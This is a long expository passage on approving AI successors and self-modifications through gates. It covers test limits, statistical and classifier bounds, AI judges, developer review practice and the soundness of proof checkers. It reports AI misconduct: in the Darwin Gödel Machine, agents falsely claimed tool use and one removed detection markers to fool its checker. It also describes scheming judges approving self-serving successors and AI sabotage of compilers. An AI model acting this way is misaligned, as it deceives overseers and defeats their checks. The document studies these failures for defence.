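These proofs concern the worst case, which a gate might rarely encounter. To see how ordinary programs behave, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions for a simple simulated machine. Only 1.6% were unsafe. Among unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2%, a 16-step test missed 2.9%, and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. A 64-step test missed two programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

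The results were very different for programs written to defeat the gate. Pérez-Acle built eight gates and, for each, a version of D aimed at it, and tested them with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The gate that ran the program for the whole time limit was always right, while the seven faster gates were wrong at every limit. Some of these mistakes would do no harm in practice, since a gate that forbids everything is wrong only because it refuses a program that then behaves well. But the gate that ran the program for half the time limit approved one that performed the forbidden operation soon after the test ended.

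The figure of 128 steps does not establish a safe length for testing AI agents, because agents write long programs that wait for dates, messages and other programs, rather than random sequences of 24 instructions. A proposer may also have learned what the gate tends to approve. A controller that behaves well until next August would hardly ever arise by chance, but anyone could write one on purpose. Pérez-Acle also excluded programs whose status the available methods could not settle, and these may well include some of the hardest cases.

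For some requirements, a longer test does not help even with random programs. When the test compared what a program published under two different secrets, it wrongly rejected up to 0.37% of the compliant programs of a given length, and this share stopped falling at 64 steps. The wrongly rejected programs published the same endless sequence under both secrets but at different speeds, so one run was always behind the other when the test stopped.

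### When approved updates make a system worse

Tests with a time limit also make possible part of what Moser and colleagues had shown to be impossible. Suppose the gate runs each of a fixed number of proposals for at most T steps and returns one that scores higher than the present system within that time. This search always ends, never returns a proposal that fails to raise the score, and finds an improvement if the proposals include one. D can no longer defeat the search, because D would have to run the whole search inside itself, which takes more than T steps, so it would score nothing.

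The guarantee covers only the score under the time limit. Moser and colleagues show how far this score can diverge from real performance over several updates. A benchmark might have ten tasks with a limit of one minute each. The first system solves all ten but always takes slightly too long, so it scores 0. Each update makes the system fast enough at one task but unable to do another. This raises the score by 1, so the gate is right, by its own measure, to approve the update. After five updates, the score has risen to 5, but the number of tasks the system can solve has fallen from ten to five.

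The example is contrived, since few developers would begin with a system that scores zero, but it requires only a habit of rewarding speed, without a hostile proposer or self-reference. A two-minute limit would expose the whole decline. Moser and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the short limit for routine decisions and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer one. The operator should also keep the original system for comparison, because each new version may be only slightly worse than the one before. It is still unknown how fast performance can decline if the proposer adapts to the schedule of longer tests.

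### Choices for the designer

Someone judging an existing gatekeeper can start with its advertising. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) suggests asking students which products make claims that, taken literally, contradict Rice's theorem. A gatekeeper advertised as accepting any program, always answering, stopping everything unsafe and never blocking anything safe would be one. The supplier must have given up at least one of these properties, and the buyer should find out which. Giving up completeness is usually the right choice if the fallback is acceptable.

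Designers can also restrict what the proposer may submit. If controllers must be tables, or networks of a fixed size without loops, many questions unanswerable for programs in general can be answered by a finite, though possibly very long, calculation. A controller that can download and run new code loses this advantage.

The wording of a specification also affects whether it can be checked or enforced. No finite evidence can confirm or refute the requirement "The controller eventually answers every request", but a simple timer can enforce "The controller answers within one second, or the fallback acts". Pérez-Acle recommends requirements that a program meets by visibly doing something, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts. Prohibitions cannot take this form, so the designer has to either accept a gate that refuses some safe programs or block the forbidden operation while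 the program runs.

Refusals should come with a reason and a way to appeal. Experience with eBPF suggests that developers will otherwise spend time rearranging safe programs until the gate happens to accept them, and may press for a looser gate. A certificate is a good form of appeal because it lets the gate approve more without loosening its rules. The gate should limit the time it spends on each certificate and refuse if time runs out.

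A gate that approves updates based on test scores needs a different kind of evidence. Lu points out that a higher score alone does not show that a successor will do better in use. The paper describes a method that compares the old and new systems side by side on fresh tests, with an allowance for the difference between test and real conditions. For the tank, the engineers could run both controllers on demand records the developer has never seen, and approve the new one only if it outperforms the old one by more than that allowance.

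## Approving successors when no proof can be had

Nobody can supply a certificate for most successors that people want to deploy today. A proof about the tank's controller depends on a permitted range and an equation for the water, and a language model that writes software or advises people has no equivalent of either. The operator can either refuse every such successor or accept weaker evidence: test results, a statistical bound, a trained classifier's output or another AI's assessment.

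### What each kind of evidence establishes

Suppose the learned controller's network is too large for any verifier. The engineers instead run it on 3,000 simulated days of demand, and the level stays in range every time. This proves only that the controller works on those 3,000 days. They can conclude more if they drew the days at random from the conditions that the controller will meet. A controller that fails on a share p of such days passes n tests with probability

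(1 − p)ⁿ

If a controller fails on one day in 1,000, it has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 independent test days without a failure. Engineers who see 3,000 clean days can therefore be 95% confident that the controller fails on fewer than one day in 1,000. In general, n clean days support a claim, at the same confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a controller fails on fewer than one day in a million would therefore take about three million clean days.

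This reasoning fails if the engineers keep testing new controllers until one passes. If each bad controller has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 bad controllers will pass. In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a survey of self-improving robots, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) warn that even tests hidden from the developer lose their value when people repeatedly use the results to select candidates. In one benchmark they describe, coding agents did well on the tests they could consult but lost 19 to 41 points out of 100 under conditions they had not seen.

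| Evidence | What it can establish | What it adds to the trusted computing base |
|---|---|---|
| Test suite | The successor behaved acceptably in these cases | The scoring code, and whatever keeps the proposer from altering it |
| Statistical bound | Failures are rarer than a stated rate, with stated confidence | The sampling method, and the assumption that real use resembles the tests |
| Learned classifier | The successor resembles earlier ones that people labelled safe | The labels, the training process and the classifier's weights |
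| AI judge | A capable reader found nothing wrong | The entire judge, including whatever aims it has |

Only the first two leave the gate small. A trained judge can also be surprisingly poor at simple tasks. Luo and colleagues report a test in which 13 AI models watched robots and judged whether each attempt had succeeded. The best reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5, and none exceeded 0.60 on assembly work with a lot of contact between parts. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys roughly 150 verifiers for robots, from human reviewers to formal rules and learned models, and concludes that all of them involve trade-offs.

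### The cost of approving a million changes

A system that improves itself may propose changes continually, so even a gate with a small error rate will eventually approve a dangerous one. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Arsenios Scrivens calculates what must be given up to prevent this. Suppose a classifier scores each proposed change. The scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for unsafe changes and on 1 for safe ones. The gate accepts a change if its score exceeds a threshold.

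Let N be the number of changes and B the total risk budget, which is the sum, over all N changes, of the probability that the gate would accept the change if it were unsafe. Let Δ be the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. The most good changes that any such gate can pass, on average, is

U = N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For a million changes, a budget of 1 and a separation of 1, the calculation goes as follows:

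1. Spread evenly, the budget allows the gate to accept one in a million unsafe changes.
2. One unsafe change in a million scores above 4.753, so the threshold must be there.
3. Safe scores centre on 1, so a safe change passes only if it scores 3.753 standard deviations above its own average. The probability is Φ(−3.753), or about 0.0000872.
4. Multiplying by a million gives about 87.

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, no other rule based on the same scores can pass more safe changes than a threshold does at the same rate of wrong approvals. Dividing the budget unevenly doesn't help either. If the gate used all of it on the first 100 changes, it could accept 1% of unsafe ones, but it would pass only about nine safe changes and then have to refuse everything else.

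Both totals are sums of rates, calculated under opposite assumptions. The 87 assumes that all million proposals are safe, while the budget of 1 is the expected number of wrong approvals if all of them are unsafe. If half are safe, the gate approves about 44 safe changes and an average of 0.5 unsafe ones.

The result also depends heavily on how well the scores separate safe from unsafe changes. By the same formula, the ceiling rises from 87 to about 2,950 at a separation of two standard deviations, and to about 39,800 at three. Scrivens reports separations of only 0.059 to 0.091 in three physical control systems. Even at 0.091, the gate would pass fewer than two good changes in a million.

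The bound matters much less for a developer who approves a few models a year. With ten models, a total risk budget of 0.1 and tests that separate safe from unsafe models by three standard deviations, the gate can pass about three quarters of the safe ones. Scrivens likewise accepts that a classifier may be adequate for up to about 100 changes if the risk budget is generous. Classifiers become unworkable when self-modification is continual and automated.

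### How much better a proof-based gate does

Scrivens compares the classifier's ceiling of 87 with about 500,000 for a gate that demands proof. The 500,000 is a million multiplied by an assumed pass rate of one half. The two pass rates measured in the paper were lower, at 0.352 and 0.286, and would give 352,000 and 286,000. Even 286,000 is more than 3,000 times the classifier's ceiling.

The proof-based gate starts from a system already known to be safe with some margin m. It also needs a number L, the most that the system's behaviour can change for each unit of change in its internal settings. Any new settings closer to the original than

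r = m/L

must then be safe. Suppose the old controller never lets the tank fall below 16, which leaves a margin of 6, and changing its settings by one unit can never alter the level by more than 2. The gate can accept every change smaller than 3 units without running a single test.

But all those approvals lie within the same small region around the original controller. Hundreds of thousands of them may be slight variations on one design rather than successive improvements. To go beyond that region, someone has to establish a new margin and a new L. When Scrivens derived L mathematically for a network the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the region had room for only about 3.5 ordinary training steps.

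Proof and statistics are also less opposed in this comparison than they appear, because a classifier could score each change by its distance from the original and apply the same cutoff, r. The bound assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap at every score, so it wouldn't apply here, where no change within distance r is unsafe. But the classifier itself gives no reason to believe that those changes are safe.

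In the paper's test on GPT-2 itself, this reason rested partly on an estimate. Scrivens adjusted 147,456 added parameters and called the model safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice the starting value of 16.3. To estimate L, Scrivens tried changes in 100 random directions at seven sizes and multiplied the result by five as a precaution, which gave 0.168. The formula would allow a radius of 16.31/0.168, or about 97, but Scrivens capped it at 2.53. All 50 random changes tested inside that radius were safe.

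By the earlier rule, 50 clean tests show only that fewer than about 6% of such random changes are unsafe. They show even less about a proposer that looks for the most damaging direction, because 100 random directions in 147,456 dimensions are unlikely to include it. The changes also had almost no effect, since the worst one used only 0.05 of the 16.31 margin. Scrivens calls the guarantee conditional on L and provides an unconditional one only for systems with up to 17,408 parameters. Perplexity is also a weak specification of safety, because a model can predict text well and still follow harmful instructions.

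### Selecting successors by their test scores

The original Gödel machine, a theoretical design, would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite was beneficial. The systems named after it that people have built rely on tests. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues started with a simple coding agent and let it edit its own program. They tested each new version on programming tasks and archived the working ones as possible parents for later versions. The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

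The same project produced a clear case of cheating. Some agents claimed to have used software tools that they had never run. The researchers detected this with special markers in the agents' logs and asked the system to fix the problem. One descendant removed the markers, and the detector then gave it a perfect score even though the false claims had not stopped. A gate must therefore keep both its decision rule and its measuring equipment where the proposer cannot edit them.

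Another weakness of a fixed test is that agents stop improving once they have learned everything it can distinguish. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the evaluator improves too. The system divides the search into phases. In each phase, one frozen evaluator grades every agent while challengers to it develop. At the end of the phase, the system scores the evaluator and its challengers on trusted examples with known answers, such as software changes that people had accepted or rejected. A challenger takes over only if it scores higher. The system then deletes every grade that depended on the old evaluator, because grades from different evaluators are not comparable.

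The comparison uses a cautious estimate of each evaluator's accuracy, one that the true accuracy probably exceeds. With the 5% cutoff used for coding agents, an evaluator that gets ten out of ten examples right receives about 0.76, and one that gets 85 out of 100 right receives about 0.78, so a short lucky run is not enough to win. If every estimate is within η of the true score, the new evaluator can be worse than the old one by at most 2η. These losses can add up over many replacements if the system estimates the scores afresh each time. Scoring every evaluator on the full set of trusted examples avoids the problem.

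On DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, the resulting coding agent solved 82.1% of the tasks kept out of the search, compared with 75.0% for the agent from a similar search with a fixed evaluator. The benchmark's own tests still applied to the agent, and the improved evaluator supplemented them. The evidence is weaker for writing scientific papers, where no such tests exist. The acceptance rate rose from 21.8% to 40.5%, but AI judges decided which papers to accept. The University of Cambridge's announcement, *The Red Queen hypothesis*, describes the work as preliminary.

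For a gatekeeper, the rule for replacing the evaluator is more useful than the scores. It allows a learned judge to be upgraded without approving itself, provided the examples and the scoring software stay out of the system's reach. *Veritas* (2026) applies a similar rule to software that writes verifiers for AI tasks. A mechanical check first rejects edits that mention a particular task or benchmark. An edit that passes is kept only if the verifiers then agree better with official labels on tasks reserved for this purpose. Only four of 32 rounds produced an edit that was kept.

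But these rules show only that the new judge does better on cases like the trusted examples. Most of these systems also select for performance rather than safety. An agent that solves more programming tasks may also be more likely to delete a customer's files.

### When a faulty judge shapes what comes next

A wrong verdict does more damage when the successor learns from it. Luo and colleagues report an extreme case from SEAR, a robotics system that Wang and colleagues tested in simulation. In one run, an AI agent wrote a program to recognise successful attempts and saved it for later use. The program later declared 699 attempts successful, but 91% of those verdicts were wrong. By the end of the run, the robot succeeded in 4.6% of attempts, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% in two related runs without the program.

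The 91% comes from a single run and covers only the attempts that the program passed, so it is not a general error rate for robot verifiers. The comparison with two other runs also can't prove that the program caused the poor result. It is plausible that it did, because a robot that learns from failures labelled as successes will repeat those failures.

A successor can also keep a harmful change after the tests that led to it are replaced. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on an AI system that rewrites its own agents. The researchers planted tasks involving websites with security certificates that no recognised authority had issued. The system solved these tasks by adding a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure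 code for harmless tasks, even after further improvement on a clean set of tests. An operator who discovers a bad test should therefore go back to a version from before it was used.

A successor may not notice when its own methods have stopped working. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) tested programs from self-improving agents that contain checks for this. In AppWorld, a simulation of everyday phone apps, 16 programs failed under each of seven changes to their surroundings. Their own checks missed 95% of these 112 failures. A separate, general monitor missed 62%, so an operator could hardly rely on it alone. The programs' own checks did better in two games, missing about half of the failures in the video game Seaquest and few or none in Craftax.

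A gate can also be too lenient or too strict. In one simulated study that Luo and colleagues cite, a robot agent got worse within a few rounds when it accepted every revision to its software. When a revision had to beat the current version first, success on unseen tasks rose from 51% to 67%. In another study, a very cautious statistical gate accepted no updates, a less cautious one accepted 31.6%, and adopting every update led to better learning than either gate. Less effective learning is worth accepting when updates could be dangerous, but not when a bad update does no lasting harm.

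### Letting a trusted AI approve a stronger one

An AI judge could in principle notice problems that nobody thought to test for, and some researchers expect people to rely on such judges eventually. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) argues that as AI systems become more capable, developers who refuse to rely on AI judgement will fall behind, and that measures for containing an untrusted AI will stop working at some point. People would then let AIs do nearly all the work of building and checking their successors, ideally while remaining able to correct them.

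The AI should be compared with the human reviewers it would replace, who make mistakes, get tired and sometimes leak secrets. If it is better at the work than they are and at least as trustworthy, replacing them reduces the risk. Its ability is fairly easy to test. Developers can watch it work for months, or remove two years of research from its training data and see whether it can rediscover the results. Trustworthiness is harder to test, because people need to know that the AI will keep behaving as well when they can no longer check its work.

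The first AI could approve a slightly stronger system rather than a vastly superior one. That system would approve the next, so each judge would face only a small step beyond what people or earlier AIs had tested. But errors accumulate. If each approval has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that 50 in a row are right is only about 61%. The argument therefore depends on later AIs finding and repairing earlier mistakes. Redwood Research calls this condition a "Basin of Good Deference", in which AIs are aligned and wise enough to make their successors more so. The essay expresses fair confidence that something like this exists, but uncertainty about how hard it is to reach. It tentatively puts the chance of success above 90%, given a good start and about a month's lead over outside dangers.

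For the same reason, Redwood Research would hand over to AIs that are only slightly more capable than they need to be. Weaker systems are easier to oversee and less likely to be scheming, which means pretending to share people's aims until they can act on their own.

That estimate leaves out much of the difficulty, because the essay mostly assumes that somebody has already ruled out scheming. A scheming judge would pass every test of its judgement and then approve a successor that served the judge's own ends. If developers find signs of scheming and train the model until the signs disappear, they may only have taught it to hide them. Developers would do better to keep a scheming detector out of training and use it to choose between models trained in different ways. But each choice reveals a little about what passes, and after enough attempts a scheming model may pass by chance, like one of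 the 20 bad controllers.

Even an honest judge may be wrong in ways that nobody notices. People can reward an AI for finding a bug because they can confirm the bug. But if they cannot tell good arguments about a successor's safety from bad ones, rewarding the arguments they like will train the judge to be persuasive rather than accurate. Supporters hope that competence and honesty learned on checkable tasks will carry over to uncheckable ones. They may be right, but this is a prediction about how training generalises, and a gatekeeper that relies on it is very different from one that checks divisions and inequalities.

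Adding more judges, like repeating one judge's checks, helps only if their mistakes differ. Models with different training data and methods would be safer than copies of one model, though they may still have learned many of the same errors from people. (A proposal called Scientist AI would instead build a judge that makes predictions and has no goals of its own.)

An operator can limit the damage an AI judge can do by letting it veto successors but not approve them alone. The tank's gate would install a new controller only if the judge raised no objection, and would still check every inflow against the permitted range. A mistaken or dishonest judge could then block good controllers or let through one that wastes water, but it could not get an out-of-range inflow past that check. This works only for properties that a small program can check, and people want an AI judge mainly for properties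 that such a program can't check.

### How AI developers approve models now

Companies that build the most capable models currently combine tests, monitoring and written arguments. The evaluation group METR examined one such argument in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but more because the models' abilities were limited than because of safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples left out of the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

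An argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited is the least useful kind for approving a successor. It may be sound for today's model, but it weakens with each gain in ability, and the developer wants to approve a more capable model next. The developer then needs evidence about the model's aims or about the safeguards, and METR found that part of the case weak.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a shorter wait of 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on improving AI capabilities.

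A delay produces evidence only if people use it to look for faults. If testers ran 10,000 realistic tasks a day for 14 days and found no serious failure, they could be 95% confident that such failures occur in fewer than about one task in 47,000. That would be useful, but a model that recognises tests could still behave differently afterwards. The delay also gives outsiders time to examine a model before it has influenced its successor, while refusing it would still cause little disruption.

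Today, the company that proposes a successor usually also decides whether to approve it. METR could criticise Anthropic's argument, but its review gave it no power to stop a model. Amodei's plan would let the government block training it considered too risky, so the company would no longer have the final say.

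## Showing that the checker is correct

When a successor does come with a proof, the gate's decision is only as reliable as the program that checks the proof. One mistake in that program can be enough for a capable proposer to get anything approved. If the mistake allows a proof of a contradiction, then in ordinary logic the proposer can prove every other statement too, including "this controller is safe".

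### Three claims

Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, turn Davis's earlier list of what can go wrong with a computer-checked proof into three claims to establish:

1. The logic is sound, so its rules never lead to a false conclusion.
2. The checker's source code implements that logic.
3. The machine runs the source code faithfully.

Suppose the tank's checker must confirm that a controller is safe at every whole-number level from 10 to 100. Someone submits a controller that adds 5 units at level 100, which could raise the level to 103. The checker might approve it because its logic contains a bad rule, such as that a controller is safe everywhere if it is safe at levels 10 and 50. Or the logic may be right, but the programmer's loop stops at 99. Or the code may be right too, but the compiler, which translates it into instructions for the processor,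 drops the last pass through the loop.

The first claim is usually the easiest to establish, because most provers use logics that mathematicians have studied for decades. The second is an ordinary problem of software verification. The third is hard because it involves so much code. The soundness of a prover with a small kernel depends on at most a few thousand lines of its own code, but the prover typically runs on an OCaml or Lisp system whose source code takes up 15 to 50 megabytes. Davis and Myreen note that developers have usually assumed that these systems work.

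### Two ways to keep the checker small

One standard design, used in proof-carrying code, separates finding a proof from checking it. A prover satisfies the de Bruijn criterion if it can write out every step of its proofs for a much simpler program to check.

The other design, used in LCF, puts a protected kernel inside the prover. The programming language has a data type called "theorem", and only the kernel can create data of that type. Each kernel function corresponds to a rule of the logic. For example, one takes the theorems s = t and t = u and returns the theorem s = u. The programming language becomes part of the trusted computing base because it prevents the rest of the prover from creating theorems without calling the kernel.

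HOL Light is the best-known small example. Harrison's *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* describes a kernel of about 400 lines of OCaml, with ten rules of inference, three mathematical axioms, and two rules for introducing definitions. HOL stands for higher-order logic, which is strong enough for most ordinary mathematics.

Separate checking seems better for a gatekeeper because it leaves a file that others can check later with other programs, and the proposer's code never has to run alongside the checker. In the LCF design, the search code and the kernel share one running program, so hostile search code may be able to attack the kernel's memory instead of its logic. The two designs can be combined, because an LCF kernel can record its steps for another program to check.

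### Verifying HOL Light

Even a 400-line kernel can contain subtle mistakes. For example, the statement "some number x is different from y" is true whatever y is. A prover has to let users replace y with other expressions, but if it simply replaces y with x, it gets "some number x is different from x", which is false. A correct kernel renames the original x first. Harrison reports that almost all the implementation errors in HOL Light and its relatives involved renaming of this kind.

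Harrison used HOL Light to verify a model of HOL Light's own kernel. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent logic of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, so Harrison proved two similar results. The first proves higher-order logic consistent, using an extra axiom that a sufficiently large set exists. The second needs no extra axiom but covers only a weaker logic, which lacks the axiom that infinite sets exist. An error in renaming variables would usually produce a contradiction in the weaker logic too, so the second result addresses most of the practical concern.

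A bug in HOL Light could have produced the proof that HOL Light has no bugs. Harrison thinks a bug that nobody had noticed elsewhere is unlikely to have affected this proof. HOL Light can also export its proofs to Isabelle/HOL, a prover with a similar logic but very different code. This is reassuring if bugs affect proofs only by accident, but not if someone is looking for them.

Harrison's proof also had gaps. It left out the two rules for definitions, and it covered a hand-made model of the OCaml code that omitted some of the code's shortcuts for speed. *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, by Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, added the missing rules. It also presented a working kernel in CakeML, a programming language designed for verified software, and a proof that the kernel creates only valid theorems. The team planned to extend the proof to machine code using CakeML's compiler, which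 its developers have proved correct. Abrahamsson, Myreen, Kumar and Sewell did so in 2022 with Candle, a verified version of HOL Light.

### Milawa, down to the machine code

Davis and Myreen had already established all three claims for a prover called Milawa, whose kernel has 1,700 lines of Lisp. Milawa can replace its own proof checker with a more powerful one, and their theorem covers everything it accepts afterwards.

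They used another prover, HOL4, to prove that Milawa's logic is sound and that the kernel implements it. For the third claim, they wrote a new Lisp system, Jitawa, solely to run Milawa. Jitawa consists of 8,200 lines of verified machine code for x86, the family of processors found in most personal computers. They then combined the three proofs into a single theorem: when Milawa runs on Jitawa, every statement it prints as a theorem is true.

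The theorem allows the program to stop with an error message at any time, for instance when memory runs out. So a version of Jitawa that always stopped immediately would satisfy the theorem, just as a gate that refuses everything is sound. Davis and Myreen showed that Jitawa was useful by using it to run Milawa through its whole start-up sequence, which includes many long proofs.

The project took about four person-years and found two minor bugs but no soundness errors. The bugs surprised Davis and Myreen because many careful people had already read the kernel. Both bugs also appeared in the text of Davis's dissertation. One was a harmless omission from a table. The other let the kernel accept certain badly formed definitions, though Davis and Myreen could not see how anyone could use it to prove a false statement. Expert readers missed these mistakes in 1,700 lines written to be obviously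 correct, so reading the code is not enough to check a gatekeeper.

### What stayed unverified

Some of what Milawa depends on lies outside the proof:

- A 200-line program in C reserves memory and then starts the verified code.
- The operating system has to protect Milawa from other programs and handle its input and output.
- The proof uses a model of the processor that covers only some x86 instructions. An earlier 32-bit version of the model had extensive tests against real processors, but the 64-bit version had fewer.
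- HOL4, which checked the proof, runs on its own unverified software and hardware.
- People still have to read the definitions in the theorem.

The processor is the hardest of these to deal with, because no proof can show that a physical object matches its mathematical description. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a forum essay, gives the example of Rowhammer, an attack in which a program repeatedly reads the same memory cells until the contents of neighbouring cells change. The program never writes to those neighbouring cells, so the attack falls outside any model in which memory changes only when a program writes to it.

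The tank's engineers can avoid much of this work. To check each inflow, they need only a program that compares a few numbers, not a general prover. The program could be a few dozen machine instructions on a simple processor with no operating system, and several people could independently verify each instruction. The engineers would need a general proof checker only if they wanted to approve the learned controller in advance.

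### Compilers that hide their own faults

Most checkers are compiled with an unverified compiler. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson explained why reading source code can't rule out sabotage by a compiler. An attacker alters a compiler so that it adds a secret way in whenever it compiles a particular program, such as the one that checks passwords. A second alteration makes the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiles a new version of itself. The attacker can then delete them from the compiler's source code. Anyone who reads the source of the compiler or the password program finds nothing wrong, but the compiled password program still contains the secret way in.

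A gatekeeper is an obvious target for sabotage. A compromised compiler could add an instruction that makes the checker approve any certificate containing a certain number. An AI system that writes much of a company's software might also have the opportunity to alter the company's compilers.

David A. Wheeler's defence, diverse double-compiling, uses a second, unrelated compiler:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. This produces a new compiler. Its instructions differ from the suspect's, but it should behave the same way, because it came from the same source.
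2. Use the new compiler to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result, bit by bit, with the suspect compiler.

If the suspect compiler is unaltered and was compiled from that source by itself, the two files should be identical. A hidden alteration would show up as a difference unless the second compiler contained the same alteration. The second compiler can be slow and crude, which makes it easier to find one that an attacker is unlikely to have tampered with. The method works only if the compiler always produces the same output from the same source, and people still have to read the source.

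Another defence is to build everything from a program small enough to inspect by hand. In 2023, the developers of Guix, a software distribution, announced that they could build their compilers and other tools step by step from a 357-byte seed program. This removes the need to trust old compilers, but the early steps still run on an existing operating system and processor, which have to be trusted.

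The operator can also run independently written checkers on processors from different manufacturers and approve a proposal only if they all accept it. A fault in one checker's compiler or processor would then usually cause a refusal. Milawa's approach goes further for the part it covers, because a proof about the exact bytes that run holds whichever compiler produced them.

### Errors in Lean and Rocq

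Provers have a better record than human reviewers, but not a perfect one. Harrison mentions an announcement that a prover had solved an open problem. People later traced the supposed solution to a bug in the prover. Errors are easier to find now that AI models can read a kernel's source code.

Extending a small kernel can introduce soundness errors, as happened with Lean. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) notes that nobody reported a soundness error in Lean 3's kernel during its release history. The developers extended the kernel for Lean 4, mostly to make it faster, and introduced some soundness errors. Carneiro wrote a second checker in Lean itself and began to prove it correct, which exposed one of these errors.

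On 22 July 2026, Lean (2026) released a fix for a kernel error that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. The error could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement. But an attacker could use it only by running hostile code in the same process as the kernel, where easier attacks already existed. Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs, was not affected.

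Comparator did not protect against the next error. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in a different programming language. The postmortem that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* explains that the two programs had unrelated bugs. The kernel failed to check one part of the proof, and that part contained an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted.

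Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a report of the kernel error, and nanoda's bug had been fixed a week earlier. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI had seen the report about nanoda. One of Lean's developers suggested that both bugs were discovered at about the same time because AI models had become able to find them. The kernel error also affected Carneiro's checker, where the relevant part of the design was copied from the kernel.

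The August release of Lean listed 12 changes to strengthen the kernel, including both July repairs. Five fixed soundness errors, and a sixth fixed a possible one. Two of the five errors could also make comparator accept an invalid proof when it ran without another checker such as nanoda.

Errors outside the kernel can mislead people too. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a nonsensical proof that Lean displayed as checked. The fault was in a basic function for handling text, which the researchers came across while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Earlier that year, *who watches the watchers* (kirancodes, 2026) described a memory error in Lean's runtime, the software that supports Lean programs as they run. A proof about a program's source code doesn't cover the runtime, so this error was a failure of the third claim.

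Other provers have similar problems. Rocq, formerly called Coq, assigns types to numbered levels to prevent a paradox in which a type contains itself. OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* (2026) records an error that stops Rocq from enforcing a constraint between two levels, so it accepts a proof of a false statement. Rocq's command for listing a proof's assumptions then reports nothing unusual, and the entry lists no fix. The forum essay on adversarial robustness counted 83 reports of false proofs in a third system, Agda, nine of which were still open.

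These errors are unlikely to affect an honest proof. The Collatz error, for instance, required input that Lean's normal interface would have rejected. A mathematician who wants to know whether a theorem is true can therefore still rely on Lean. A gatekeeper faces more risk, because its proposer may benefit from a false proof and be very good at finding one.

### A gatekeeper that did not stay small

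The eBPF verifier, which decides whether programs may run inside the Linux kernel, has grown much more than Lean's kernel. It had roughly 2,000 lines of code when Linux adopted it in 2014 and more than 20,000 a decade later. At the industry defect rate that Wagner gives, the 2014 version would have had two to ten defects and the later version 20 to 100.

Programmers wanted loops, function calls, larger programs and fewer refusals of safe code, and each addition meant more trusted code.

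Some of the errors had serious consequences. In 2020, the security researcher Manfred Paul showed at a hacking contest that the verifier miscalculated the possible range of certain numbers and therefore approved a program that could take control of the whole machine. In 2023, a testing tool written at Google revealed that the verifier sometimes skipped a path through a program because it wrongly treated the path as equivalent to one it had already checked.

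Linux distributions responded by preventing ordinary users from loading eBPF programs by default, leaving that to trusted administrators. The operator of an AI gatekeeper can't limit submissions to trusted parties, because the gatekeeper exists to judge an untrusted proposer. It is better to freeze the checker's rules early and let the proposer contest a rejection by supplying a certificate.

### Putting a number on the remaining doubt

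In 2012, Bev Littlewood and John Rushby published a way to calculate how much a simple checker adds to the safety of a complex system. They considered a system with two "channels", one complex and one simple, that fails only if both channels fail on the same demand. The complex channel certainly has faults, so it has a failure rate, but the simple one may have none, so people can instead estimate the probability that it is imperfect.

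Suppose the learned controller proposes a dangerous inflow once in 1,000 decisions, and there is a 1% chance that the checker has a flaw. If the checker is perfect, no dangerous inflow gets through. If it is flawed, assume the worst, that it approves every dangerous inflow. Then

P(a dangerous inflow gets through) ≤ 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

Multiplying the failure rates of two imperfect programs would be less reliable, because programs tend to fail on the same difficult cases. John Knight and Nancy Leveson demonstrated this in 1986 by having 27 programs written separately from the same specification and running each on a million test cases. The programs failed together much more often than if their failures had been independent. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem because a perfect checker has no difficult cases. They need only the weaker assumption that the controller makes dangerous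 proposals no more often when the checker is flawed.

At one decision a minute, the tank's gate makes 525,600 decisions a year, so a bound of 1 in 100,000 allows about five dangerous approvals a year on average. That average combines a 99% chance of none with a 1% chance that the checker is flawed and lets through up to about 526 a year. Running the checker more often doesn't average out the 1%, because it is the chance that this particular checker is flawed.
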